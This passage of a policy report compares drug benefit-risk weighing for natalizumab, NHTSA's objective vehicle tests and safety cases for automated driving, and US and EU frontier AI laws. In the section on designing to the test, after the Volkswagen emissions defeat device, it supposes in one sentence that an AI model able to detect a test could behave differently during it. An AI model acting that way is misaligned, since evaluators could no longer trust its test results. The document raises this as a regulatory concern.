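The FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* lists the conditions. Doctors, pharmacies, infusion centers and patients all had to register. Before each infusion, staff had to give the patient a written explanation of the risks and complete a checklist. If an answer was worrying, the doctor had to approve the infusion. Doctors had to decide every six months whether each patient should continue, and Biogen had to report any confirmed PML case to the FDA within 15 days.

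The framework did not exist in 2006, but the FDA later used this decision to illustrate it. The table applies the framework to what the agency knew that June.

| Subject | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Relapsing MS causes repeated attacks and can become severely disabling. | The disease is serious enough to justify a substantial risk. |
| Current treatments | Other drugs exist, but some patients do not respond to them or cannot tolerate them. Natalizumab seemed about twice as good at preventing relapses, but no trial had compared it directly with the main alternatives. | Some patients still need a better drug. |
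| Benefit | Compared with placebo, 260 fewer patients in 1,000 relapsed and 120 fewer became more disabled. | The benefit is large, and it matters to patients. |
| Risk | Three patients had developed PML and two had died. The estimated rate was 1 in 1,000 over 18 months. Nobody could predict, prevent or cure the infection. | The risk is grave but rare. It may be higher with other immune drugs or longer use. |
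| Risk management | Registration and regular checks could catch cases early, but nobody had shown that this would save lives. | Patients should take natalizumab without other immune drugs, generally after other treatments have failed, and under close monitoring. |
| Overall conclusion | The long-term risk is the main uncertainty. | The benefits outweigh the risks for this narrower group. |

The 2006 estimate of the risk was too low for the way patients went on to use the drug. The worldwide rate later reached 4.08 per 1,000, and about 70 to 75 percent of those infected survived, according to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*. Longer treatment probably explains much of the increase, since the risk rises after two years.

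Jones and Katz, who worked in the FDA division that oversaw natalizumab, ended their presentation on the restrictions by asking, "Does it really help?" Registration could not prevent the infection, but it let the FDA follow almost every patient and find out who was most at risk. The risk factors include long treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies showing past infection with the virus. A neurologist told Practical Neurology (2012) that natalizumab is "a different drug for different patients". *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab*, a study of 1,307 patients, estimated individual risks from less than 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 50.

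The decision to bring natalizumab back has held up reasonably well, even though the risk proved about four times the original estimate. The drug's benefit left a wide margin for error, and the FDA kept collecting data and revised the label as it learned more. The statute also requires the FDA to withdraw an approval when new evidence means a drug is no longer shown to be safe, and it lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend an approval immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

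### Should the FDA put numbers on the balance?

Some people have urged the FDA to assign numerical weights to benefits and risks and calculate the result. The agency declined in 2013, writing that such weights involve judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complex model would hide those judgments from the public. It also thought such models were best suited to yes-or-no decisions, whereas many of its decisions are about what restrictions to impose.

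IMI PROTECT's *Weighted Net Clinical Benefit (w-NCB)* illustrates the method with natalizumab. It gives PML a weight of 55.9, worsening disability 5.6 and relapse 3.9, so that one case of PML counts as much as about ten cases of worsening disability. Multiplying each weight by the difference between natalizumab and placebo gives:

- disability: 5.6 × 0.12 = 0.67 in favor of the drug
- relapse: 3.9 × 0.26 = 1.01 in favor
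- PML: 55.9 × 0.001 = 0.06 against

PML would have to occur in 12 of every 1,000 patients to cancel the disability benefit alone (0.67 ÷ 55.9). That threshold depends on what natalizumab is compared with. Interferon beta-1a, an older MS drug, also slows disability, and natalizumab's estimated advantage over it is only 3 percentage points. A PML rate of 3 in 1,000 would cancel that advantage, and the actual rate later rose above that. With relapses and the minor side effects included, natalizumab stays ahead of interferon until PML reaches about 20 in 1,000, roughly the risk that researchers later found in the most vulnerable patients.

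The weights matter just as much. If someone considers PML a hundred times as bad as worsening disability, the break-even rate against placebo, counting disability alone, falls from 12 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000.

Other researchers used quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of full health as one and a year of illness as less. In *Quantifying the Risks and Benefits of Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues (2007) estimated that over two years an average patient gained 0.033 of a year of full health, or 12 days, from fewer relapses and less disability, and lost 0.001 to PML. In a later model, *A risk benefit analysis of natalizumab across PML risk sub groups*, interferon did as well as natalizumab only when the PML risk was more than ten times higher.

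The weights are debatable, as the FDA said, but its own method also relies on them. A reviewer who decides that natalizumab's benefits outweigh its risks has implicitly decided how many relapses are worth one fatal infection. A simple calculation lets critics see that choice and change it, whereas the FDA's framework does not require reviewers to state what rate of PML would have changed their minds. The FDA's objection is stronger against elaborate models, in which dozens of assumptions can affect the result.

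By 2023 the FDA had become more open to calculation. In its guidance, the agency accepts that extra analyses can help when the trade-offs are complex or the uncertainties are large, provided that its staff can check the data, methods and assumptions. The results may inform a decision but do not determine it.

### Whose preferences count

Patients influenced the 2006 decision directly. At the committee's meeting, people with MS, their relatives and their doctors described how natalizumab had helped, and patients said they would accept the risk of PML. The FDA later cited this testimony as evidence of an unmet need. But people who travel to a hearing to ask for a drug may not be typical of those who will take it.

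The FDA now encourages companies to study preferences more systematically by asking a broad and representative sample of patients which risks they would accept for which benefits. It considers such studies most useful when a drug's risks are serious, when patients disagree, or when their priorities may differ from those of doctors.

Patient preferences, however, cannot replace the substantial evidence of effectiveness that drug law requires. The FDA will also refuse a drug that would do more harm than good across the intended population, even if some patients would knowingly accept the risk. It is more willing to approve a drug when doctors can identify the patients likely to benefit, or when patients can tell early whether the drug is helping and stop if it isn't.

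When the FDA rejects a drug because it judges the risks greater than the benefits, it overrides the choice of well-informed patients whose unusual values would lead them to take it. The rejection is easiest to defend when the benefit is small and the harm is irreversible and hard to predict, because patients then have little reason to expect the drug to do them more good than harm. It is harder to defend when patients understand the odds and have no other treatment left.

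### What the weighing requires

If Congress had banned any drug that kills more than 1 patient in 10,000, people with severe MS would have lost natalizumab, an unusually effective treatment. A fixed limit loose enough to allow natalizumab would also have allowed an equally deadly headache pill. By weighing risk against benefit, the FDA can approve natalizumab and reject the headache pill. It can also approve a drug for some groups of patients and not others.

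Weighing benefits against risks makes the FDA's decisions less predictable. The agency concedes that two of its experts can agree on all the facts about a drug and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks. A company therefore can't know in advance exactly how much harm the agency will accept.

Weighing benefits against risks also requires a defined use. In 2006 the FDA weighed the benefits and risks of natalizumab as the only drug taken for relapsing multiple sclerosis, mostly by patients for whom other drugs had failed. A different disease or patient group would have required a new assessment. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, so there is no single balance of benefits and risks to assess.

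Benefits and risks are easiest to weigh when both fall on the same person. An MS patient who accepts the danger of PML stands to gain from the drug and has signed a form acknowledging the risk. Opioid painkillers also harm people who were never prescribed them, through misuse, accidental exposure and overdose. The FDA counts those harms too, and Congress recognized in 2018 that it has the authority to do so. But the framework has no rule for weighing one person's pain relief against the overdose of another person who has not agreed to the trade.

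Finally, weighing a drug's benefits against its risks requires a reliable measure of the benefits. The FDA could tolerate natalizumab causing a fatal infection in 1 patient in 1,000 because controlled trials had shown how many patients the drug spared from relapse and disability. It had no comparably reliable figure for aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug whose two trials conflicted. Before approval, rare harms are usually harder to measure than benefits because companies often choose the size of their trials to prove that the drug works. The FDA may therefore first approve a drug with a fairly good estimate of its benefit but very little knowledge of its worst risk.

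## Objective tests for vehicles, from crash dummies to automated driving

A carmaker certifies its own cars, so it has to work out for itself whether they are acceptable, while a drug company gets that decision from the FDA. Self-certification is fair only if the manufacturer can tell in advance what would count as a failure. Congress therefore required, in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, that safety standards be stated in objective terms. The standards must also be practicable and contribute to safety. These criteria are now in section 30111 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code.

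### Why self-certification needs a measurement

The Act defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on its size, how avoidable it is and the value of the activity. NHTSA makes that judgment when it writes a standard and turns it into a measurable requirement. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the requirement, not that they are free of unreasonable risk.

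If a standard required only that brakes be "reasonably effective", a company could test its brakes carefully, certify the car in good faith, sell 100,000 cars and then face a recall because a government engineer disagreed about what is reasonable. If the standard instead gives a stopping distance from 60 miles per hour on a specified surface, the company and the government can measure the same thing. The House committee behind the 1966 bill wanted measurements to settle every question of compliance "without recourse to any subjective determination". The Sixth Circuit quoted the committee's words in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

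The drawback is that NHTSA cannot require anything until it has a working test. The 1972 case arose because the agency wrote its airbag rule before it had such a test.

### The airbag rule and its dummy

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a seat belt requirement, but only 20 to 30 percent of occupants used lap belts, and only 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. NHTSA therefore decided to require passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant, and set a final deadline of August 1975. The carmakers insisted that only airbags could meet the requirement, and the judges found no evidence to the contrary.

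To test a car, engineers would crash it into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour with instrumented dummies inside. To pass, the car had to keep the deceleration of each dummy's chest to no more than 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity), except in very short peaks. The load on each upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds, and a calculated score for the head could not exceed 1,000. The rule also included angled, side and rollover tests.

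Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and a group of importers asked the court to strike the rule down, but lost on most points. The judges held that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist, because Congress wanted to push the industry to innovate. The judges also let the agency prefer airbags to belts, although belts worked extremely well when people wore them. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt had died in a crash below 60 miles per hour.

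The carmakers won on objectivity. The court held that a test is objective if it gives identical results under identical conditions, if a rational procedure can demonstrate the outcome decisively, and if instrument readings rather than people's opinions determine compliance. The judges took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety's comments on an early draft of the rule. The Center, a consumer group, later defended the rule in court.

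The dummy did not meet the definition. NHTSA had borrowed its specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose own subcommittee regarded the document as a guide to building a research tool. It had three gaps:

- The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head.
- The chest could vary enough in construction to produce widely different decelerations.
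- The head had no precise specification, so its instruments could give different readings for the same blow.

Two laboratories could therefore each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars, and get readings of, say, 55 g and 65 g, so one car would pass and the other would fail.

NHTSA replied that it would publish a better specification later. In the meantime, it would not penalize a company whose own tests showed compliance if differences between the dummies explained why the agency's results differed. The court called this assurance "illusory". To apply it, officials would have to use judgment to decide whether the company had tested properly, whether its dummies met the specification and whether the dummies accounted for the discrepancy.

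The Center for Auto Safety warned that throwing out a safety rule because of a flawed dummy would let a minor detail defeat the whole rule. The judges answered that the injury limits and the test procedure were the core of the rule. Congress had told NHTSA to set the required performance and let manufacturers choose the hardware, so without a sound test there was no proper requirement. NHTSA could tell a company to invent a restraint, but the company should not also have to invent the device for measuring its performance.

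The court struck out the dummy specification, kept the parts of the rule that did not depend on it, and postponed the passive-restraint deadline until a reasonable time after NHTSA had written a better specification. It also told the agency to reconsider the rule for convertibles, which could not pass a rollover test designed for cars with metal roofs.

The ruling caused some delay, but NHTSA had a new dummy specification within a year. Airbags became compulsory only in the late 1990s, and most of the later delay came from changes of policy. These included the repeal of the passive-restraint requirement, a decision the Supreme Court overturned in the 1983 *State Farm* case.

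### How NHTSA fixed the dummy

NHTSA had already pointed out that a dummy is a measuring instrument and that it could freeze the design with blueprints. In 1973 it did so in Part 572 of its regulations, which specifies dummies by engineering drawings and calibration tests. The version that represents an average man today, the Hybrid III, has a calibration test for each of the gaps the court identified:

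- Technicians drop the head 14.8 inches onto a steel plate. Its peak deceleration must be between 225 and 275 g.
- They swing the neck on a pendulum and stop it abruptly. In the forward test, the head must rotate between 64 and 78 degrees.
- They strike the chest with a 51.5-pound probe at 22 feet per second. The breastbone must move inward by 2.50 to 2.86 inches.

A test can be objective without being perfectly repeatable. The calibration ranges allow the head's readings to vary by 10 percent in either direction, but manufacturers know the size of that variation and can leave a margin for it.

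The current frontal test is harder than the 1972 version in some respects and easier in others. The table compares the limits for the average male dummy.

| Measure | 1972 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Speed into a fixed barrier | 30 mph | Up to 35 mph with belts; 20 to 25 mph without |
| Head | Severity index of 1,000 | Head injury criterion of 700 |
| Chest deceleration | 60 g, except for very short peaks | 60 g, except for peaks totaling 3 milliseconds or less |
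| Chest compression | No limit | 63 millimeters (2.5 inches) |
| Load on each upper leg | 1,400 pounds | 10,000 newtons (about 2,250 pounds) |

A crash at 35 miles per hour involves 36 percent more energy than one at 30 (35² ÷ 30² = 1.36). The standard also limits forces on the neck and requires the test to be repeated with a dummy the size of a small woman.

The head injury criterion combines how hard the head decelerates with how long the deceleration lasts. For any interval within the crash, engineers calculate:

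(length of the interval in seconds) × (average deceleration in g)^2.5

The score is the highest value for any interval of up to 15 milliseconds. A steady 70 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 615 and passes, while 80 g scores about 859 and fails. Because of the exponent, doubling the deceleration makes the score 5.7 times as high.

These readings stand in for injuries, much as a scan can stand in for a clinical benefit in a drug trial. The carmakers had also argued in 1972 that the dummy poorly predicted what would happen to a person, but the court did not decide that question. A test can therefore meet the court's definition of objectivity by giving consistent results and still measure the wrong thing.

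### Brakes that passed the test and failed on the road

Standard 121, for trucks with air brakes, had this problem in the 1970s. It required a truck to stop within a set distance without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking its wheels for more than a moment. NHTSA's first proposal allowed 217 feet from 60 miles per hour, which takes an average deceleration of about 0.55 g. By 1976 the agency had lengthened the allowed distance in stages to 293 feet, or about 0.41 g.

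Even so, most manufacturers needed stronger front brakes and an antilock system, a small computer on each axle that released the brake when a wheel began to lock. Some trucks could easily meet the early requirement. According to *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, a 1978 Ninth Circuit decision, the problems began with mass production. Radio signals could disable the antilock system without warning, and the stronger brakes could then make a truck jackknife or swerve. One freight company found that 65 percent of the devices it spot-checked on its trailers malfunctioned, and General Motors found that 59 percent did not work. Some drivers disconnected the warning lights, and Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses when they arrived.

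NHTSA admitted in court that it had done no compliance testing in the year after the rule took effect. The judges thought the goals were sound, but held that the standard was neither reasonable nor practicable when NHTSA put it into force. They suspended the requirements for stopping distance from 60 miles per hour until the agency had better evidence that trucks with the new systems were safe in use. NHTSA had to make sure, "with all reasonable probability", that its rule did not make the roads more dangerous than before.

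The judges also separated objectivity from practicability. NHTSA specified test surfaces by skid number, a measure of friction, with 75 for a dry road. The truck companies complained that skid numbers change with time and use. The court held that the test was still objective, because identical surfaces would give identical results, but that it was not practicable, because no company could keep its track at exactly 75. If friction alone limits braking, a truck that stops in 293 feet at a skid number of 75 needs about 314 feet at 70 (293 × 75 ÷ 70). To be sure of passing, a company would have to build a truck that could stop in time on a slicker surface than the rule specified.

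NHTSA said it allowed for this by testing on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. The court wanted the allowance in the rule, because a later administrator could withdraw an informal promise. It also objected that small firms that turn a bare chassis into a dump truck or cement truck could not afford to road-test each one. NHTSA had to give them another method that it would accept as proof of due care.

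The word "practicable" also brings cost into vehicle law. Jones (1988), then NHTSA's chief counsel, reviewed the case law in *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act*. The agency has to examine economic effects carefully. In 1972 the Seventh Circuit found that NHTSA had applied new-tire requirements to retreaded tires without adequately studying whether the retreading industry could survive them. Hardship alone would not have invalidated the rule, and the court might have accepted it if retreads were clearly a major hazard.

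The D.C. Circuit held in 1979 that NHTSA must also consider whether drivers will accept a device. A device that performs well on a test track doesn't protect anyone if people disconnect it, as they did with the antilock systems.

### Standard 127 and the limits of scripted scenarios

A crash test measures how a vehicle's structure and restraints behave in one physical event. Automatic emergency braking also depends on software, which must detect an imminent collision using cameras, radar or both, and brake if the driver does not brake hard enough. NHTSA issued Standard 127 for these systems in May 2024.

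In the tests, a car approaches a vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or braking. Other runs use pedestrian dummies, including an adult crossing the road and a child running out from behind parked cars. Some of these runs take place in the dark. The car passes only if it makes no contact. It must avoid a stopped vehicle by itself at up to 50 miles per hour, and at up to 62 when the driver brakes too gently. To check for false alarms, testers also drive the car over a steel plate and between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test.

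The system must also work outside the tested speeds. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported that it has to brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles per hour and for pedestrians at up to 45. But the standard does not require it to avoid the collision at 90.

None of this is in force yet. NHTSA amended the standard six months after issuing it, correcting an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario among other changes (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked the D.C. Circuit to review the standard. The Trump administration then imposed a regulatory freeze. Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (April 2026) that carmakers were uncertain when the rule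 would take effect and in what form.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance date for its automatic emergency braking rule from September 2029 to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a way to check that a system can detect its own malfunctions. NHTSA is asking for data on false braking and on whether the requirements are practicable.

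Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Twenty manufacturers voluntarily promised to install it and have now done so on nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The dispute over Standard 127 is therefore about how well the systems must work. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was also speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

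The 2025 test results can support either side. They show that companies need to improve their systems, and a standard that forces new technology is meant to make them do so. But brakes that engage for no reason can cause crashes, and after *Paccar* NHTSA has to take that possibility seriously. Two more years would be reasonable if the agency used them to measure false braking on public roads.

The test scenarios are narrow. Standard 127 has no test with a bicycle, so a system could pass every run and still fail to recognize a cyclist. NHTSA could add tests with bicycles, and perhaps with motorcycles, wheelchairs and deer, but each new test takes years of research and rulemaking, while software can change overnight.

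### Designing to the test

Manufacturers know what a fixed test contains, so they can improve a car's results without making it equally safe in other crashes. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which a barrier strikes only the outer quarter of the front end on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it, but some reinforced only that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed as well.

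Volkswagen went further by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized the fixed pattern of the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. An AI model that can detect a test could likewise behave differently during it.

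Harm can also come from honest compliance. In the early 1990s Standard 208 required cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at 30 miles per hour. This took an airbag that inflated very forcefully, and some of these bags killed children and short drivers sitting close to them. NHTSA has attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags in low-speed crashes, most of them in cars built before the 1998 model year. The danger was known by 1972, when the *Chrysler* opinion mentioned an airbag developer that expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard. But the compliance test had no child dummy, so a bag that could kill a child could still pass. NHTSA added child and small female dummies in 2000 and reduced the maximum speed of the unbelted test.

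Defenders of fixed tests reply that the government wants companies to design to the test, provided that the test resembles real crashes. Engineers of cars rated good in the older IIHS frontal test were certainly aiming for that rating, and IIHS found that drivers of those cars were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

Regulators can also make a test harder to exploit. They can require compliance across a range of speeds and choose the exact speed when they run the test, as Standard 127 allows. They can ban software that detects the test and check products in ordinary use. NHTSA can also order a recall for a safety defect, even if the car meets every standard.

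This reply is convincing for crash structures, because metal that protects people at 35 miles per hour will usually protect them at 33. It is weaker for software, because engineers cannot assume that performance changes smoothly between test points. A program that handles one school bus correctly may mishandle another that looks slightly different.

### Federal rules for automated driving

No federal standard yet tests whether a computer drives well. NHTSA's standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, while states decide who may drive. An automated driving system takes over the driver's job, so it doesn't fit neatly into either system of regulation.

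NHTSA has started by trying to remove regulatory obstacles to vehicles that no human will ever drive. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement that such vehicles, including Tesla's planned Cybercab, have a manual brake pedal. They would still have to stop as well as other cars. *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (Chemello, 2026) reports that the agency also proposed new procedures for testing their brakes. NHTSA had raised this testing problem with Google in 2016, when it had no way to run its brake tests on a car without the usual controls.

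A test of driving itself is much further off. The Office of Management and Budget's published list of planned regulations includes a rulemaking on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies", the things any driver must be able to do, and devise tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The first request for comments was planned for October 2026. Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's head, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends. He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

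Recent failures show what such tests would have to cover. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars have also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison has told the industry to keep its vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. In September, city transportation officials also asked NHTSA, in NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), to address the needs of first responders.

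The result of a test of how an automated car responds to a school bus might depend on the car's speed, the bus's position, its lights, the weather, the time of day, the slope of the road, other traffic and whether a child is visible. With four settings for each of these eight factors, there are 65,536 combinations (4⁸). At ten minutes a run, testing one car in all of them would take about 455 days without a break. NHTSA could test a small random sample, or run every combination in a simulator, but someone would have to show that the simulator's results matched those on real roads.

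### A safety case in place of a test

Some members of Congress want to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February. Under the bill, a company could not sell an automated driving system without a safety case supporting its conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury".

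The safety case would describe the hardware and software and define the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. The company would have to include its hazard analysis, its test results and the criteria it used to judge those results good enough. It would also have to explain how the system meets a list of competencies, including detecting pedestrians and cyclists, responding to emergency vehicles and school buses, obeying traffic laws and coming to a safe stop when it cannot continue.

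NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to write a safety standard requiring a safety case for each version of a system. If it missed the deadline, it would have to tell Congress why. The agency could ask to see a safety case but would not have to approve it before sale. The draft that a House committee considered in January would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, according to a legal analysis that Smart Cities Dive described.

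The bill would also require companies to report serious crashes and, for five years, the miles their systems drive. With both figures, NHTSA could calculate crash rates and compare them with the predictions in the safety cases.

The bill has not advanced far. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on February 10 (CongressDocket, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the Energy and Commerce Committee had left major provisions on automated vehicles out of its part of the surface transportation bill. Another part of that bill, BUILD America 250, covers automated commercial vehicles such as trucks and resembles Latta's bill in many ways. In July, Ogozalek (2026, *Graves*) reported that the House would not take up the transportation bill until after its August recess. Campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon it in mid-November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats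 to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

The best argument for a safety case is that the developer knows its system far better than NHTSA does. A robotaxi in Phoenix and a truck on a Texas interstate face different hazards, and a fixed set of tests would be incomplete for both. A safety case requires the developer to look for hazards specific to its system and explain how it has dealt with them. It can also combine evidence from simulations, test tracks and public roads.

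Road mileage alone would take too long to show that an automated driving system is as safe as human drivers. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95 percent confidence that its system's death rate is no higher, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death (3.0 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million). After a software update, the old miles count only if the company can show that the change did not affect safety. It would make that argument in a safety case.

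The main objection is that "unreasonable risk" cannot be measured with an instrument. The company would choose its own acceptance criteria and then conclude that it had met them. Two competent engineers could read the same safety case and disagree, which the 1966 Act was meant to prevent. Such a standard fits poorly with Morrison's aim of giving manufacturers certainty.

The bill tries to solve this by letting NHTSA set "objective content requirements". An inspector can check objectively whether a safety case contains a hazard analysis, but not whether the analysis is good. If the standard has to satisfy both the 1966 criteria and the *Chrysler* definition, the enforceable part may be only a list of required chapters. Congress could avoid this by exempting safety cases from the ordinary objectivity rule, but manufacturers would then lose the protection they won in 1972.

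Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. A company that wants to sell its system has an even stronger reason to conclude that the system is safe.

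This weakness matters more because the bill would limit the states' power. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that states could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle if its manufacturer had developed a safety case that met the Act's requirements. People injured in a crash could still sue. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that the group had "grave concerns" about the bill's broad assertion of federal authority.

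A safety case would work better alongside fixed tests than in place of them. NHTSA could test the competencies it knows how to measure, such as stopping for a school bus, and vary the details so that companies could not train their software on the exact scenarios. The safety case would cover hazards that nobody has a test for. It would be a meaningful check only if someone outside the company had to read it and could reject it before the vehicle went on sale. Latta's bill does not require outside review or the power to reject.

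## The safety standards written into AI laws and bills

The phrase "unreasonable risk" in Representative Latta's bill on automated driving dates from the 1966 vehicle act. In 2024 California legislators tried to apply the same phrase to general-purpose AI, but the US laws enacted since then do not use it as a limit on what a company may release. These laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most US laws and bills identify them by the computing used to train them, usually more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

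### SB 1047 and reasonable care

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. To be covered by the final bill, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train, as well as meet the computing threshold. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

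Drafts from the summer of 2024 used a phrase from reactor law, requiring a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. One draft specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, which is also how the NRC and the courts read the phrase. In August legislators replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

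Reasonable assurance concerns how confident someone can be in the result, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaved. A company that runs every test its competitors run and finds nothing alarming has probably taken reasonable care, even if the tests are too crude to rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon. But it may be unable to give reasonable assurance, because nobody knows enough about the model. The August change therefore shifted some of the risk of scientific ignorance from the developer to the public. It also gave developers a standard that courts routinely apply in negligence cases.

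The final bill also kept a rule that a developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer would judge that risk first, without needing government approval. California's attorney general could then sue, and a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

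Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Since he objected mainly to which models the bill covered, the veto is weak evidence that a reasonable care standard could not work.

### Disclosure in California and New York

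A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. The law does not forbid developers to create a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Instead, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it does in response. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements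 about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The words "comply with" make the law stronger than a pure disclosure rule. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company releases one anyway, the state can sue. But a company that never made that promise would not violate the law by releasing the same model. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

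New York came closer to keeping a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

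Illinois has since enacted a third law. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

Under these laws, legislators do not have to choose a limit that they could not yet justify, and regulators may learn enough from the reports to choose one later. Critics reply that the companies end up setting the standard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, criticizes letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does for laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels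 would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### The European test of acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

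The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap with a test of acceptable risk. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. These must include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
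2. It defines measurable tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and explains why a given tier would be acceptable.
3. It compares the model with those tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for changes in how people use the model.
4. It continues developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or restrict or withdraw the model.

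Reactor developers also propose their own risk targets under the NRC's Part 53, but they need the NRC to accept them. Under the Code, the company sends its framework and a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office, but does not need approval to go ahead.
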